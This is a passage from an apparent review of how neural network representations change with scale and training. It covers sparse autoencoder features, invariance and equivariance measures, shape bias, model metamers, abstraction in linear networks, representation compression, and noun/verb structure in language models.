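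A stronger penalty can also remove detail. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses a family of related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, of which k are active at once. Each differs from the general concept by a vector of length α. The autoencoder can represent them all through the general concept, or it can keep the specific differences. In an idealised model, the two options cost the same at

λ = α²k/(k − 1)

With k = 2 and α = 0.5, this threshold is 0.5. Representing only the general concept gives a lower loss when the penalty is above the threshold, and representing the specific differences as well gives a lower loss when it is below. The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the chosen penalty.

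*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The paper tested whether feature counts also keep growing as the autoencoder gets larger, using small networks with 64 hidden neurons that had learned tasks with a known, limited number of meaningful features. The autoencoders had between half and 16 times as many latents as the networks had neurons. The feature count levelled off when the penalty was at least 0.1, but kept growing when it was 0.01. At a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features entirely. The count can therefore be stable, at least in a small network with a suitable penalty.

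Finding more features in a larger model is weak evidence of an effect of model size if the researchers also used a larger autoencoder. Using the same autoencoder settings for every model makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's latents are its model's real features. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 autoencoders recovered all the known features in artificial data, although they reconstructed the data almost perfectly.

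Latents can also seem meaningful when training has hardly changed their directions. According to the survey of superposition by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values or kept its directions close to their random starting points. On a test of whether a language model could predict a latent's activity from a written description, these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and fully trained ones scored 0.90.

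With those limits in mind, Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to return to the question of the 2023 study. They tested six vision transformers with a task that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. Participants saw images that activated a feature, with maps of where it was active, and then clicked where they expected to find it in a new image. On this location score, 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum. Other participants described the features in words, and the researchers measured how closely these descriptions agreed.

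| Model | Training | Location score | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Image labels | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Image labels | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 0.443 |

The only direct comparison of size is between ViT-S and ViT-B, which has about four times as many parameters. ViT-B scored higher on both measures, but its autoencoder also had twice as many latents. The other four models are the same size as ViT-B and scored lower, so in this small set, how a model was trained mattered at least as much as its size.

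Performance on other tasks did not predict how interpretable a model was, although only a very strong correlation could have been detected with six models. Models whose features were active in small, well-defined regions scored higher. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such local features, which may be why people located its features more accurately than DINOv2's. Yet matched neurons followed the scaling law in DINOv2 and not in DINOv3, so a steady increase in matched neurons is not a reliable sign that people will find a model's features easier to recognise.

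## Whether larger image models ignore irrelevant changes to their input

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if the camera moves slightly, the light fades or the fur has an unusual pattern. A model that only has to name the animal could represent all these photographs in the same way. Larger image models tend to give more consistent answers when such details change, but this doesn't show that their representations are more invariant, because a network can represent a change in its input and still give the same answer.

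### Comparing the change with the distance between unrelated images

To measure invariance inside a network, a researcher gives it an image x and an altered copy T(x), then compares the two sets of activations, f(x) and f(T(x)). The raw distance between them means little by itself, because some networks place all images close together. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, therefore compared it with a baseline:

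invariance = (b − d) / b

Here d is the distance between f(x) and f(T(x)), and b is the distance between the representation of one image and that of an altered copy of another, randomly chosen image. Both are cosine distances, calculated as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The score is 1 if the alteration leaves the direction of the vector unchanged, and 0 if the altered copy is as far from the original as an unrelated image is.

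Suppose a network represents a photograph as (4, 3) and a rotated copy as (3, 4). Their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, so the distance d between them is 0.04. If the typical distance b between unrelated images is 0.20, the invariance score, 1 − d/b, is 0.8. A second network might have a d of 0.02 and a b of 0.04, which gives a score of 0.5. The second network would seem more invariant by raw distance, but rotating an image moves its representation half as far as replacing the image would, compared with a fifth as far in the first network.

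Cosines can also mislead when activations have a high average. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, but adding 10 to every number gives (11, 9) and (9, 11), whose cosine is 0.98. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, found that cosine scores in one image network had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of its activations. When they scored with Pearson correlation instead, which first subtracts each vector's average, the 0.63 fell to 0.11. The baseline b also partly corrects for this problem, because a high average raises the cosine between unrelated images too.

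A network that maps every image to the same point is perfectly invariant but useless. The baseline reveals this case, because b is then 0 and the score is undefined. It doesn't reveal a network that records only the average colour of an image, which would score close to 1 for rotation even though it couldn't tell most animals apart.

### Representations that change in step with the input

A representation is equivariant if it changes in a predictable way when the input changes:

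f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

T′ is the change in the representation that corresponds to the change T in the image. For example, a network might represent a picture as (3, 20), where 3 is the strength of the evidence for a cat and 20 is the cat's horizontal position in pixels. Shifting the picture five pixels to the right changes the representation to (3, 25). The evidence for a cat is invariant, while the representation as a whole is equivariant. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing. More invariance is not always better, because a program that outlines the cat needs its position.

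Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026) point out in *SEIS* that a test of a model's answers can't show whether the network has lost the information about a shift or stored it in another form. Their method finds pairs of directions, one in the representations of the original images and one in those of the altered images, along which activations are as strongly correlated as possible. The equivariance score is the average correlation. For the invariance score, they multiply each correlation by the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions, then average the results. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9 but a cosine of only 0.3, equivariance is 0.9 and invariance is 0.27, which means the information has survived but along different directions.

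Lin and colleagues applied this to ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-100. They rotated, shifted and resized the test images slightly. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34 in the deepest layers. This rise within one network doesn't mean that a network with more layers ends up more invariant. Both scores changed little after the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

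### The Lie derivative in 410 classifiers

The broadest evidence on size comes from Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, who tested 410 trained image classifiers. Instead of comparing an image with a copy that had moved several pixels, they calculated how quickly a model's output changes as the image starts to move. This rate is the Lie derivative:

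Lf(x) = d/dt [T′₋ₜ f(Tₜ(x))] at t = 0

Tₜ moves the image by an amount t, and T′₋ₜ reverses that movement in the output. A class label has no position, so a classifier's output needs no reversal, and the Lie derivative is the rate at which the output changes as the image moves. The researchers squared this rate and averaged it over outputs and images to get the local equivariance error. Suppose moving an image by 1% of its width lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.80 to 0.79 and raises that of "dog" from 0.20 to 0.21. The rates are −1 and +1 per image width, so the error for this image is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

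Gruver and colleagues found that more accurate image models had lower errors for shifts, rotations and shears. Convolutional networks are designed to handle shifts, but they had no clear advantage over transformers of the same accuracy. Within one family of vision transformers and one of convolutional networks, the models with more parameters had lower errors. A larger training set lowered the error of another model at a fixed size, and better training methods lowered the error of a third. Model size, training data and training methods mattered much more than an architectural change made specifically to keep networks steadier under shifts.

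They traced much of the remaining error to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid is too coarse to record fine detail. For example, eight evenly spaced points record six stripes as two. If the six stripes move slightly to the right, the two false ones move three times as far to the left. Convolutional networks cause aliasing when they shrink their activation maps, and transformers cause it when they cut an image into patches. The nonlinear steps in both designs add more. The researchers suspect that accurate models learn to limit aliasing.

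The trend with size concerns answers, because the outputs in these calculations are class probabilities. This matters because a confident model can have a low error without being more invariant. For two classes, let z be the difference between their scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The probability p of the first class then changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(1 − p) × dz/dt

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If a model became this much more confident, its error would be about 80 times lower, even if its scores were just as sensitive to movement. But confidence probably doesn't explain the whole trend. Gruver and colleagues also counted how often a model's top answer changed when an image moved by 10 pixels and found similar results, though this count also measures the model's answers.

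*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a comparable trend in 151 models that answer questions about images. The questions tested whether a model recognises that an object's colour, size or shape stays the same when its appearance changes. Accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, although size explained only 28% of the variation between models. Correct answers can't establish the paper's conclusion that larger models have more invariant representations. A model that ignored distance, for example, couldn't judge that two coins are the same size when one is farther away.

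### A cat with the skin of an elephant

The best-known tests of whether image models rely on the right properties set shape against texture. Geirhos and colleagues introduced them in 2018, using images that combine the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A model's shape bias, in the form given by *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), is

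shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision transformer trained on about 4 billion images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. One version chose shape over texture 87% of the time, the highest shape bias recorded for a model at that time. Most image models choose shape only 20% to 30% of the time, while people do so 96% of the time.

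Shape bias, too, measures only a model's answers, so a model can choose shape without being invariant to texture. Its representation can encode shape and texture along separate directions, as the parallel arrangement of cats and dogs does with animal and format, and its final layer can give more weight to shape. Shape bias also leaves out answers that match neither shape nor texture. On 1,000 images, a model with 90 shape answers and 10 texture answers has a shape bias of 90%, while a model with 600 and 300 has a shape bias of 67%, although it recognises the shape in far more images.

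Larger models don't always have a higher shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that in the EVA02-CLIP family, the model with 8 billion parameters had a significantly lower shape bias than the one with 5 billion, even though the larger model was more accurate.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) draws on 326 models and compares groups with the same average number of parameters, which makes it easier to separate the effects of size and training. ImageNet-21k has roughly ten times as many images as ImageNet-1k and many more classes. In adversarial training, developers slightly alter the training images to mislead the network and train it to classify them correctly.

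| What changed | Average parameters | Shape bias before | Shape bias after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks: ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k | 69 million | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Transformers: ImageNet-1k to ImageNet-21k | 85 million | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Standard to adversarial training | 86 million | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 100 to 600 passes through the data | 39 million | 0.17 | 0.27 |

The larger dataset made little difference, and the change for transformers was not statistically significant. Adversarial training had a much larger effect, although it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. A model with 86 million parameters can therefore come fairly close to the shape bias of one with 22 billion. The table doesn't rule out a strong effect of data at larger scales, because the 22-billion-parameter model was trained on nearly 300 times as many images as ImageNet-21k contains.

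Other changes in training also produce more shape-based answers without a larger model. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape in models that were guided by language during training. The study of a "developmental visual diet" also reports a marked shift towards shape, in networks trained on at most 1.5 million images that imitated the development of human vision.

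Several recent studies question the standard test of shape bias. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed texture from the background of the test images but not from the objects. This raised shape bias about as much as training on images with altered textures does, even though the networks were no better at recognising shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) found that OpenCLIP models, which learn from captioned images, showed no clear preference for shape on the standard test, and that sensitivity to shape and sensitivity to texture both contributed to their accuracy.

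In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture or colour and measured the effect, which avoided setting shape against texture. Convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, and newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance. Models for satellite images relied more on texture. Texture can be what distinguishes a forest from a field, so whether it is irrelevant depends on the task.

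### Images that match for a model but not for people

All these tests begin with a change that researchers consider irrelevant, so they can show that a model lacks an invariance that people have, but not that it ignores changes people would notice. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) searched for such changes using model metamers, which are artificial images that produce nearly the same activations as a natural image at a chosen stage of a network.

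In a network that only adds two pixels, the pairs (5, 1) and (0, 6) are metamers because both give 6, and no later layer can tell them apart. To find metamers for a real network, the researchers recorded its activations for a photograph, then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels step by step until the activations matched. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's much more closely than those of random image pairs match each other, and if the network gave both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

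This tests representations because the images match at a particular stage inside the network. People could usually recognise metamers from early stages, which looked much like the original photographs. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. This decline occurred in all five standard networks and in five others trained on larger datasets. These ten models don't form a controlled series of sizes, but more training data didn't remove the problem. Networks trained without labels also had it.

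Feather and colleagues found that a preference for texture did not explain why the metamers were hard to recognise. Training networks on images with altered textures increases shape bias, but it did not make their metamers easier to recognise. Networks that performed better on unusual images, such as line drawings and silhouettes, did not have more recognisable metamers either. A network can therefore improve on standard tests of robustness and still ignore differences that are obvious to people.

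Adversarial training made the metamers more recognisable, though those from late stages remained harder to identify than photographs. Training with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations did not help. Reducing aliasing made metamers from the intermediate stages of one network more recognisable, but hardly changed those from the final stages.

Other networks usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers too. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be specific to that network rather than required by the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this, because images that matched for several networks at once were easier for people to recognise. Transformers were a partial exception, since groups of adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that were still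 hard to recognise. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), which used a different search method, likewise found that a network's invariances varied with its architecture, training and the layer studied.

A network that copied its input would pass the metamer test perfectly, because no other image would match the original, so passing is not evidence of useful invariance. Feather and colleagues also can't generate metamers for the human brain in the same way, so they can't rule out that each person has some invariances that other people don't share. They think it unlikely that a recognition system must have as many as standard networks do, because changing the networks' training and architecture reduced them.

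### Capacity, varied data and augmentation

Comparing released models of different sizes seldom isolates the effect of size. Meta, for example, trained only the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models from scratch, according to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025). The smaller versions in that study were trained to imitate the largest, so they may have inherited its invariances. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that DINOv3 had the most stable features when the viewpoint changed, followed by DINOv2 and the original DINO, but the training data and methods also changed between these generations. SigLIP2, which learns from images and text, did much worse, so size and data alone don't determine the result.

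Bruintjes and colleagues trained one convolutional architecture on CIFAR-10 at 1, 2, 4 and 8 times its basic width, varying only the width, and shifted the test images diagonally. For each feature, they compared its activations for the shifted image with every feature's activations for the original image, after shifting the latter activations by the same amount, and took the highest correlation. The wider networks were less equivariant in their inner layers, while invariance in the final layer was about the same at every width.

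They suggest that a narrow network has to represent images efficiently, so it reuses the same feature wherever an object appears. But the score is an average over features, so the number of equivariant features could have grown with width while their share fell, as happened with the non-redundant units in Casper and colleagues' networks.

*Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) separately varied the size of very small networks and the amount of data they were trained on, using images of handwritten digits. Narrowing the middle layer from 15 units to 7 made the networks more invariant, and so did a larger training set. These networks are too small to support strong conclusions about models with billions of parameters. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) tested whether a probe could predict how an image had changed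 from the representations of larger vision transformers. Model size made no consistent difference, except that the probe did worse on brightness with the larger model, ViT-L. This could mean that ViT-L represents brightness poorly or that it has become invariant to brightness, since an invariant representation would not reveal how much the brightness changed.

The training data had a clearer effect. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using the layer just before the output. Training on ImageNet made both networks more invariant to shifts and to changes in appearance such as brightness. On average it didn't change their invariance to zooming in, and it made them less invariant to rotation and shear. The networks became more invariant to the kinds of change that explain differences between ImageNet photographs of the same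 class.

In that study, standard augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, increased invariance to shifts only slightly and had little consistent effect on other invariances. Augmentation did raise ResNet-18's accuracy, from 63.5% to 70.1% with random cropping and to 69.1% with random shifts alone. Lin and colleagues found a larger effect on invariance. When they trained ResNet-18 with the same kinds of rotation, shift and resizing that they later tested, invariance in the deepest layer rose from about 0.28 to 0.41 and equivariance from about 0.45 to 0.62. Their augmentation matched the test exactly, and augmentation probably had more to add on CIFAR-100, which has far fewer images than ImageNet.

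A model trained on enough varied data can handle a change that its developers never deliberately added to the training images. *Who Handles Orientation?* (2026) trained models to match points between two photographs of the same scene, without adding any rotated images. The model trained on the full dataset scored 52 points higher on rotated photographs than one trained on less data. The score again measured the model's output, here its estimate of how the camera had moved.

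Dehghani and colleagues also compared two vision transformers trained on the same images, with 4 and 22 billion parameters. They froze both models and fitted a linear readout to predict the distance of objects in street scenes. The squared error was 0.053 for the smaller model and 0.039 for the larger one. A more flexible readout narrowed the gap to 0.024 against 0.021, so the larger model mainly made distance information easier to read. If the larger model's representation had become more invariant to distance, which usually doesn't affect an object's name, the prediction would have been harder.

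## How abstraction changes during training

Researchers have to follow a network of fixed size as it trains to learn whether abstraction only rises or can later fall, because comparisons between finished models can't show this.

### Red squares and blue circles

Yang and colleagues worked out the answer exactly for a small linear network, in which each unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs without a nonlinear step. The network has one hidden layer and receives four classes of input: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The average hidden representation of each class has the form

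average = M + s·S + c·C + s·c·X

where s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. M is the overall mean, S encodes shape and C encodes colour. X, the interaction, encodes whatever depends on the particular combination.

The step from circle to square is therefore 2(S + X) among red shapes and 2(S − X) among blue ones. Abstraction, α, is again the cosine of the angle between these two steps. If S and X are perpendicular, this is

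α = (‖S‖² − ‖X‖²) / (‖S‖² + ‖X‖²)

Abstraction is perfect when there is no interaction and 0 when the interaction is as strong as the effect of shape, as in the crossed arrangement of cats and dogs.

Two assumptions make the training solvable. The output weights always have the best values for the current hidden layer, subject to a penalty on large weights. The shape, colour and interaction components are also perpendicular in the inputs and in the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce. Each component then grows independently of the others. If a is its strength (its squared length, in units set by the penalty), then

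rate of growth of a = k·a / (1 + a)²

where k is proportional to the component's strength in the inputs multiplied by its strength in the targets. A weak component grows exponentially, so even a modest difference in k soon produces a large gap between shape and interaction. Once a component is strong, it grows only as the square root of k times the training time, and the gap narrows again.

Let νx be the strength of the interaction divided by that of shape in the inputs, and νy the same ratio in the targets. With enough training, abstraction approaches

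final α = (1 − √(νx·νy)) / (1 + √(νx·νy))

This value does not depend on the starting weights. It is 1 if either the inputs or the targets have no interaction, for example if the targets give the shape and the colour separately.

### A peak and a slow decline

Suppose νx is 0.4 and νy is 0.1. The final ratio of interaction to shape is then √0.04 = 0.2, and the final α is 0.67. The table shows how α approaches this value when shape and interaction both start at 0.01 or both start at 1. One unit of time is how long a very weak shape component takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

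| Training time | α, starting strength 0.01 | α, starting strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 23 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The interaction's k is only 0.04 times that of shape. From a starting strength of 0.01, shape reaches a strength of 1 after about 7 units of time, and the interaction after about 177. Between those times, the network encodes shape but very little of the interaction, so α is almost perfect. α then falls as the network learns the interaction. The loss keeps decreasing while α falls, because the interaction is part of what the network has to predict.

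Yang and colleagues prove that α overshoots its final value whenever it starts below that value and νx·νy is between 0 and 1. Smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1. They also keep the network near perfect abstraction for longer, and the extra time grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the starting strength. A network with very small starting weights could therefore look permanently abstract if its training stopped before the decline.

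In one of the small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured three-dimensional shapes, α did not rise steadily and levelled off well below 1. In residual networks, larger starting weights lowered the highest α reached during training, as the theory predicts. The experiments did not cover the training of a large language model, so it is still unknown whether α peaks and declines in such models.

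### Depth and nonlinear steps

Depth changes where α ends up. In a linear network with L hidden layers, the final ratio of interaction to shape in the last hidden layer is

νx^(1/(L+1)) × νy^(L/(L+1))

More layers bring this ratio closer to that of the targets. In the example above, the final α rises from 0.67 with one hidden layer to 0.77 with four, and can't exceed the targets' α of 0.82. Extra layers raise α here because the targets are more abstract than the inputs, whose α is 0.43. If the inputs were more abstract than the targets, extra layers would lower the final α.

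The theory also predicts that α changes steadily from layer to layer, rising towards the output when the targets are more abstract. Yang and colleagues found both patterns in residual networks with two to eight blocks of layers. After training, deeper networks had more abstract last layers, and in the deepest networks, later layers were more abstract than earlier ones.

Practical networks also have nonlinear steps, which tend to weaken abstraction. Yang and colleagues prove this for very wide layers with either of two kinds of step: an S-shaped curve, and the ReLU family, whose basic version sets negative numbers to zero. The reason is easier to see if α is expressed through the similarities (inner products) between classes. Ignoring variation within a class,

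α = (similarity of same shape, different colour − similarity of different shape and colour) / (similarity of a class with itself − similarity of same colour, different shape)

Suppose the similarity is 1 for a class with itself, 0.5 for classes that share one property and 0 for classes that share neither. Then α is 0.5/0.5 = 1. After a ReLU step, and after rescaling so that the highest similarity is 1, the three similarities are 1, 0.61 and 0.32, and α falls to 0.29/0.39 = 0.74. The step narrows the gap between the two lower similarities more than the gap between the two higher ones, which creates an interaction.

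With ReLU steps, the final α also depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Even when the targets have no interaction, perfect abstraction before the ReLU step is guaranteed only if νx is at most 1.

The researchers tested the effect in trained transformers by replacing the nonlinear step in one feed-forward part with a linear one and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In the vision model DINOv3, this raised or preserved α for shape at every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model, they measured 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each. With the linear step, the average cosine between the vectors for different word pairs rose from 0.207 to 0.242, with increases in all 18 directions. Probes tested on unseen word pairs improved only slightly, from 94.4% to 95.3%. These tests compare finished models with and without the nonlinear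 step, so they don't show how abstraction develops during training.

### Beliefs that sharpen over millions of steps

A network can keep refining a representation long after it first appears. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained transformers with about 142,000 parameters on sequences of ten letters generated by a hidden process with three states. The network receives only the letters, so the best possible predictor assigns a probability to each state, such as 70%, 20% and 10%, and updates these probabilities after every letter. Farrugia-Roberts measured how accurately the network encodes these probabilities by fitting a linear probe to the last layer and recording its squared error.

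In 16 runs of 10 million steps, this error soon began to fall roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in steps reduced it by about the same factor. The network's excess loss in predicting the next letter also fell roughly as a power law. Both curves seemed to have several stretches with different exponents. Their similarity doesn't show that better representations caused the better predictions.

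The training program generated new sequences at every step, but only 3¹⁰ (59,049) different ten-letter sequences exist. A run of 10 million steps uses 640 million sequences, so each possible sequence appears about 10,000 times on average. Much of the improvement must therefore have come from representing familiar sequences more accurately.

In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error fell for about the first 30 million, then rose and seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a network of finite size can't represent the ideal beliefs exactly and approaches a nearby approximation instead. For example, if the ideal value is 1.0 and the representation moves steadily from 0 towards 1.1, its squared error falls to 0 as it passes 1.0 and then rises towards 0.01. This simple model led Farrugia-Roberts to expect the levelling-off before it appeared, but it doesn't fit the exact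 shape of the curve.

The result is more about precision than abstraction, because the probe was not tested in contexts absent from its training examples. All the networks were the same size, so the result shows only an effect of training exposure.

### Expansion and compression

Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, measured how widely a model's representations spread out during training. They trained small transformers from scratch to translate sentences into formal code, such as questions about films into database queries. They divided the range of each dimension into equal bins and calculated the entropy of the activations, which is highest when every bin contains the same number. They counted a fall in the average entropy per dimension as compression.

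Training had two phases. In the first, the medium-sized model trained on the film questions reached its highest accuracy on the training data after about 1,000 steps, and a word's identity and part of speech became more informative about its representation. In the much longer second phase, the representations slowly compressed, and each word's representation depended more on the word next to it. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of familiar words began to rise only about 10,000 steps after the first phase ended, and its final average was only 7.6%. Generalisation therefore improved as the representation of each word came to vary more with context.

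In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank in checkpoints of the OLMo 2 and Pythia language models. This is the count of occupied directions that Jha and Reagen found to grow almost in proportion to width. Effective rank dropped sharply at the start of training, grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. The Pythia models' predictions matched the frequencies of phrases in their training text most closely towards the end of the growth phase. The same models' accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose mainly as effective rank shrank again.

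The compressed models still depended on their weaker directions. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten strongest directions in OLMo 2 7B, its accuracy on SciQ science questions fell from 97% to about 16%. Removing only those ten left accuracy at 97%.

Compression doesn't measure abstraction either. If the two formats in the parallel arrangement of cats and dogs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, its effective rank is exactly 2, the same as that of the crossed arrangement. Yet α is 1 for the parallel arrangement and 0 for the crossed one.

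### Morse code and the size of a model

Conklin and Smith also compared models with 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. All went through the same phases, but the larger models ended with lower entropy per dimension and generalised better. This extra compression seems odd at first, since larger models have less need for it.

They explain this by analogy with Morse code, which uses long signals made from very few symbols. Suppose a model has to distinguish 16 messages, and each activation can range from −1 to 1. With one dimension, it needs 16 levels, and noise of 0.07 can turn one level into the next. With four dimensions, it needs two levels in each, and noise must exceed 1 to cause an error. A larger model has more dimensions, so it can use fewer levels in each, which makes its representations more robust to the small, noisy changes that training keeps making to its parameters.

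The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure robustness to noise directly. The compression was also modest, as the medium-sized model's final entropy was still about 95% of the maximum. Lower entropy per dimension doesn't mean a larger model stores less information in total, because it has up to four times as many dimensions.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, extended this work to checkpoints of OLMo 2 with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They estimated how much information the representations contain about the input and about the text that follows. An optimally compressed model would keep only the input information that helps it predict what follows. The two larger models first gained information and then compressed it, moving towards this optimum. The smallest also gained information at first, but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away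 from the optimum. Too little training is unlikely to explain its failure to compress, because the 1B and 7B models both trained on about 4 trillion tokens, which gave the 1B model far more text per parameter. Results from three sizes can't show where any threshold lies, or whether width or depth is responsible.

Li and colleagues, by contrast, saw a compression phase at every model size they examined, including sizes below 1 billion parameters. Both findings can be true because effective rank can fall without loss of information. For example, stretching one of two equally strong directions tenfold lowers the effective rank from 2 to 1.06, but the change is reversible. It is also uncertain how general compression is. Conklin and colleagues cite earlier work on small networks in which compression depended on the activation function, and other work in which networks generalised without compression.

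Across 47 open models, those closer to the optimum tended to score higher on benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. The models differed in size, training data and training methods, so the comparison can't show which of these brought a model closer to the optimum.

### "Walk" as a noun and as a verb

If training gradually replaced specific information with abstract categories, a well-trained model would represent the verb "walk" as little more than "walk" plus "verb". Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, tested this in six finished language models, using 78 English words that occur as both nouns and verbs. They averaged each word's representations separately for its noun and verb uses, then divided each average into parts:

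average = overall mean + word + class + interaction

Both uses of "walk" share the word part, while all verbs share one class part and all nouns share another. The interaction is specific to "walk" as a verb, like X in the theory of red squares and blue circles. Random variation between sentences could inflate these parts, so the researchers estimated them from separate halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common.

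The table shows each part's share of the structure in the last layer. The last column is α, estimated from these shares. If the noun-to-verb steps of different words have similar lengths, their average cosine is about class / (class + interaction).

| Model | Training tokens | Word | Class | Interaction | Approximate α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 3 billion | 83% | 7% | 10% | 0.41 |
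| BabyLM 350M | 3 billion | 81% | 6% | 13% | 0.34 |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 3 billion | 84% | 5% | 11% | 0.31 |
| Pythia 160M | 300 billion | 69% | 8% | 24% | 0.25 |
| Pythia 410M | 300 billion | 66% | 10% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 300 billion | 67% | 8% | 25% | 0.25 |

All six models contained all three parts, so abstract categories had not replaced information about particular words. The interaction was almost absent before the first layer and grew through the network. In the last layer, the preceding word's representation could predict at most about a fifth of the interaction, so most of it was not carried over from earlier in the sentence. But that share was as high as 44% a quarter of the way through the BabyLM models.

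The interaction also contained information about word class. After removing the word part and the direction common to all nouns and verbs, Houghton and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each word. In Pythia 1.4B, these probes distinguished noun uses from verb uses with 94% accuracy, compared with 50% when the labels were shuffled. The model therefore encodes the difference between nouns and verbs partly in a way shared across words and partly in a way specific to each word.

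Specific information can develop even when the data don't require it. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between words and classes. On these languages, networks with ReLU steps still developed a detectable but very small interaction in 45% of runs, which linear networks can't do. The result fits the earlier calculation, in which a ReLU step created an interaction from perfectly abstract inputs. When the language did have an interaction, networks with wider hidden layers represented more of it.

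The language models showed no comparable effect of size. The interaction's share hardly changes within each family as the number of parameters rises roughly ninefold or tenfold, but it roughly doubles from one family to the other. The Pythia models trained on about 100 times as many tokens as the BabyLM models, so the difference could reflect the late decline in α that the linear theory predicts. But the training text also differs. The BabyLM models made 20 passes through 100 million words chosen to resemble what a child might encounter, while the Pythia models trained on a much larger and more varied collection.

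The pattern was also less consistent for a second distinction, between subject and object nouns. The same calculation gives an α of 0.37 to 0.52 for the BabyLM models and about 0.45 for all three Pythia models. Comparing finished models can't settle whether longer training makes word representations more specific. Pythia's published checkpoints would allow a direct test, because researchers could repeat the measurement on one model throughout its training.

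## Comparisons with child development and what they can show

Developmental psychologists have long asked whether children's knowledge begins with broad categories or specific cases. Children and networks both start with little knowledge, and both can improve slowly for a long time and then suddenly. Children also tend to learn some things in a set order. If networks learn them in the same order, what they are learning may explain it. This explanation does not require networks to resemble brains.

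### Canaries, salmon and the order of learning

Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order for a linear network with one hidden layer that learns to predict the properties of the item it receives.

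In a small example adapted from theirs, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. Singular value decomposition, the method behind contexture theory, splits this information into patterns, each with a strength s. The network's version of a pattern has a strength a, which grows as

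a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength and the learning rate sets the unit of time. The table shows when each pattern reaches half its final strength if a₀ is 0.001.

| Pattern | Strength in the data (s) | Half-learned, with a hidden layer | Half-learned, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
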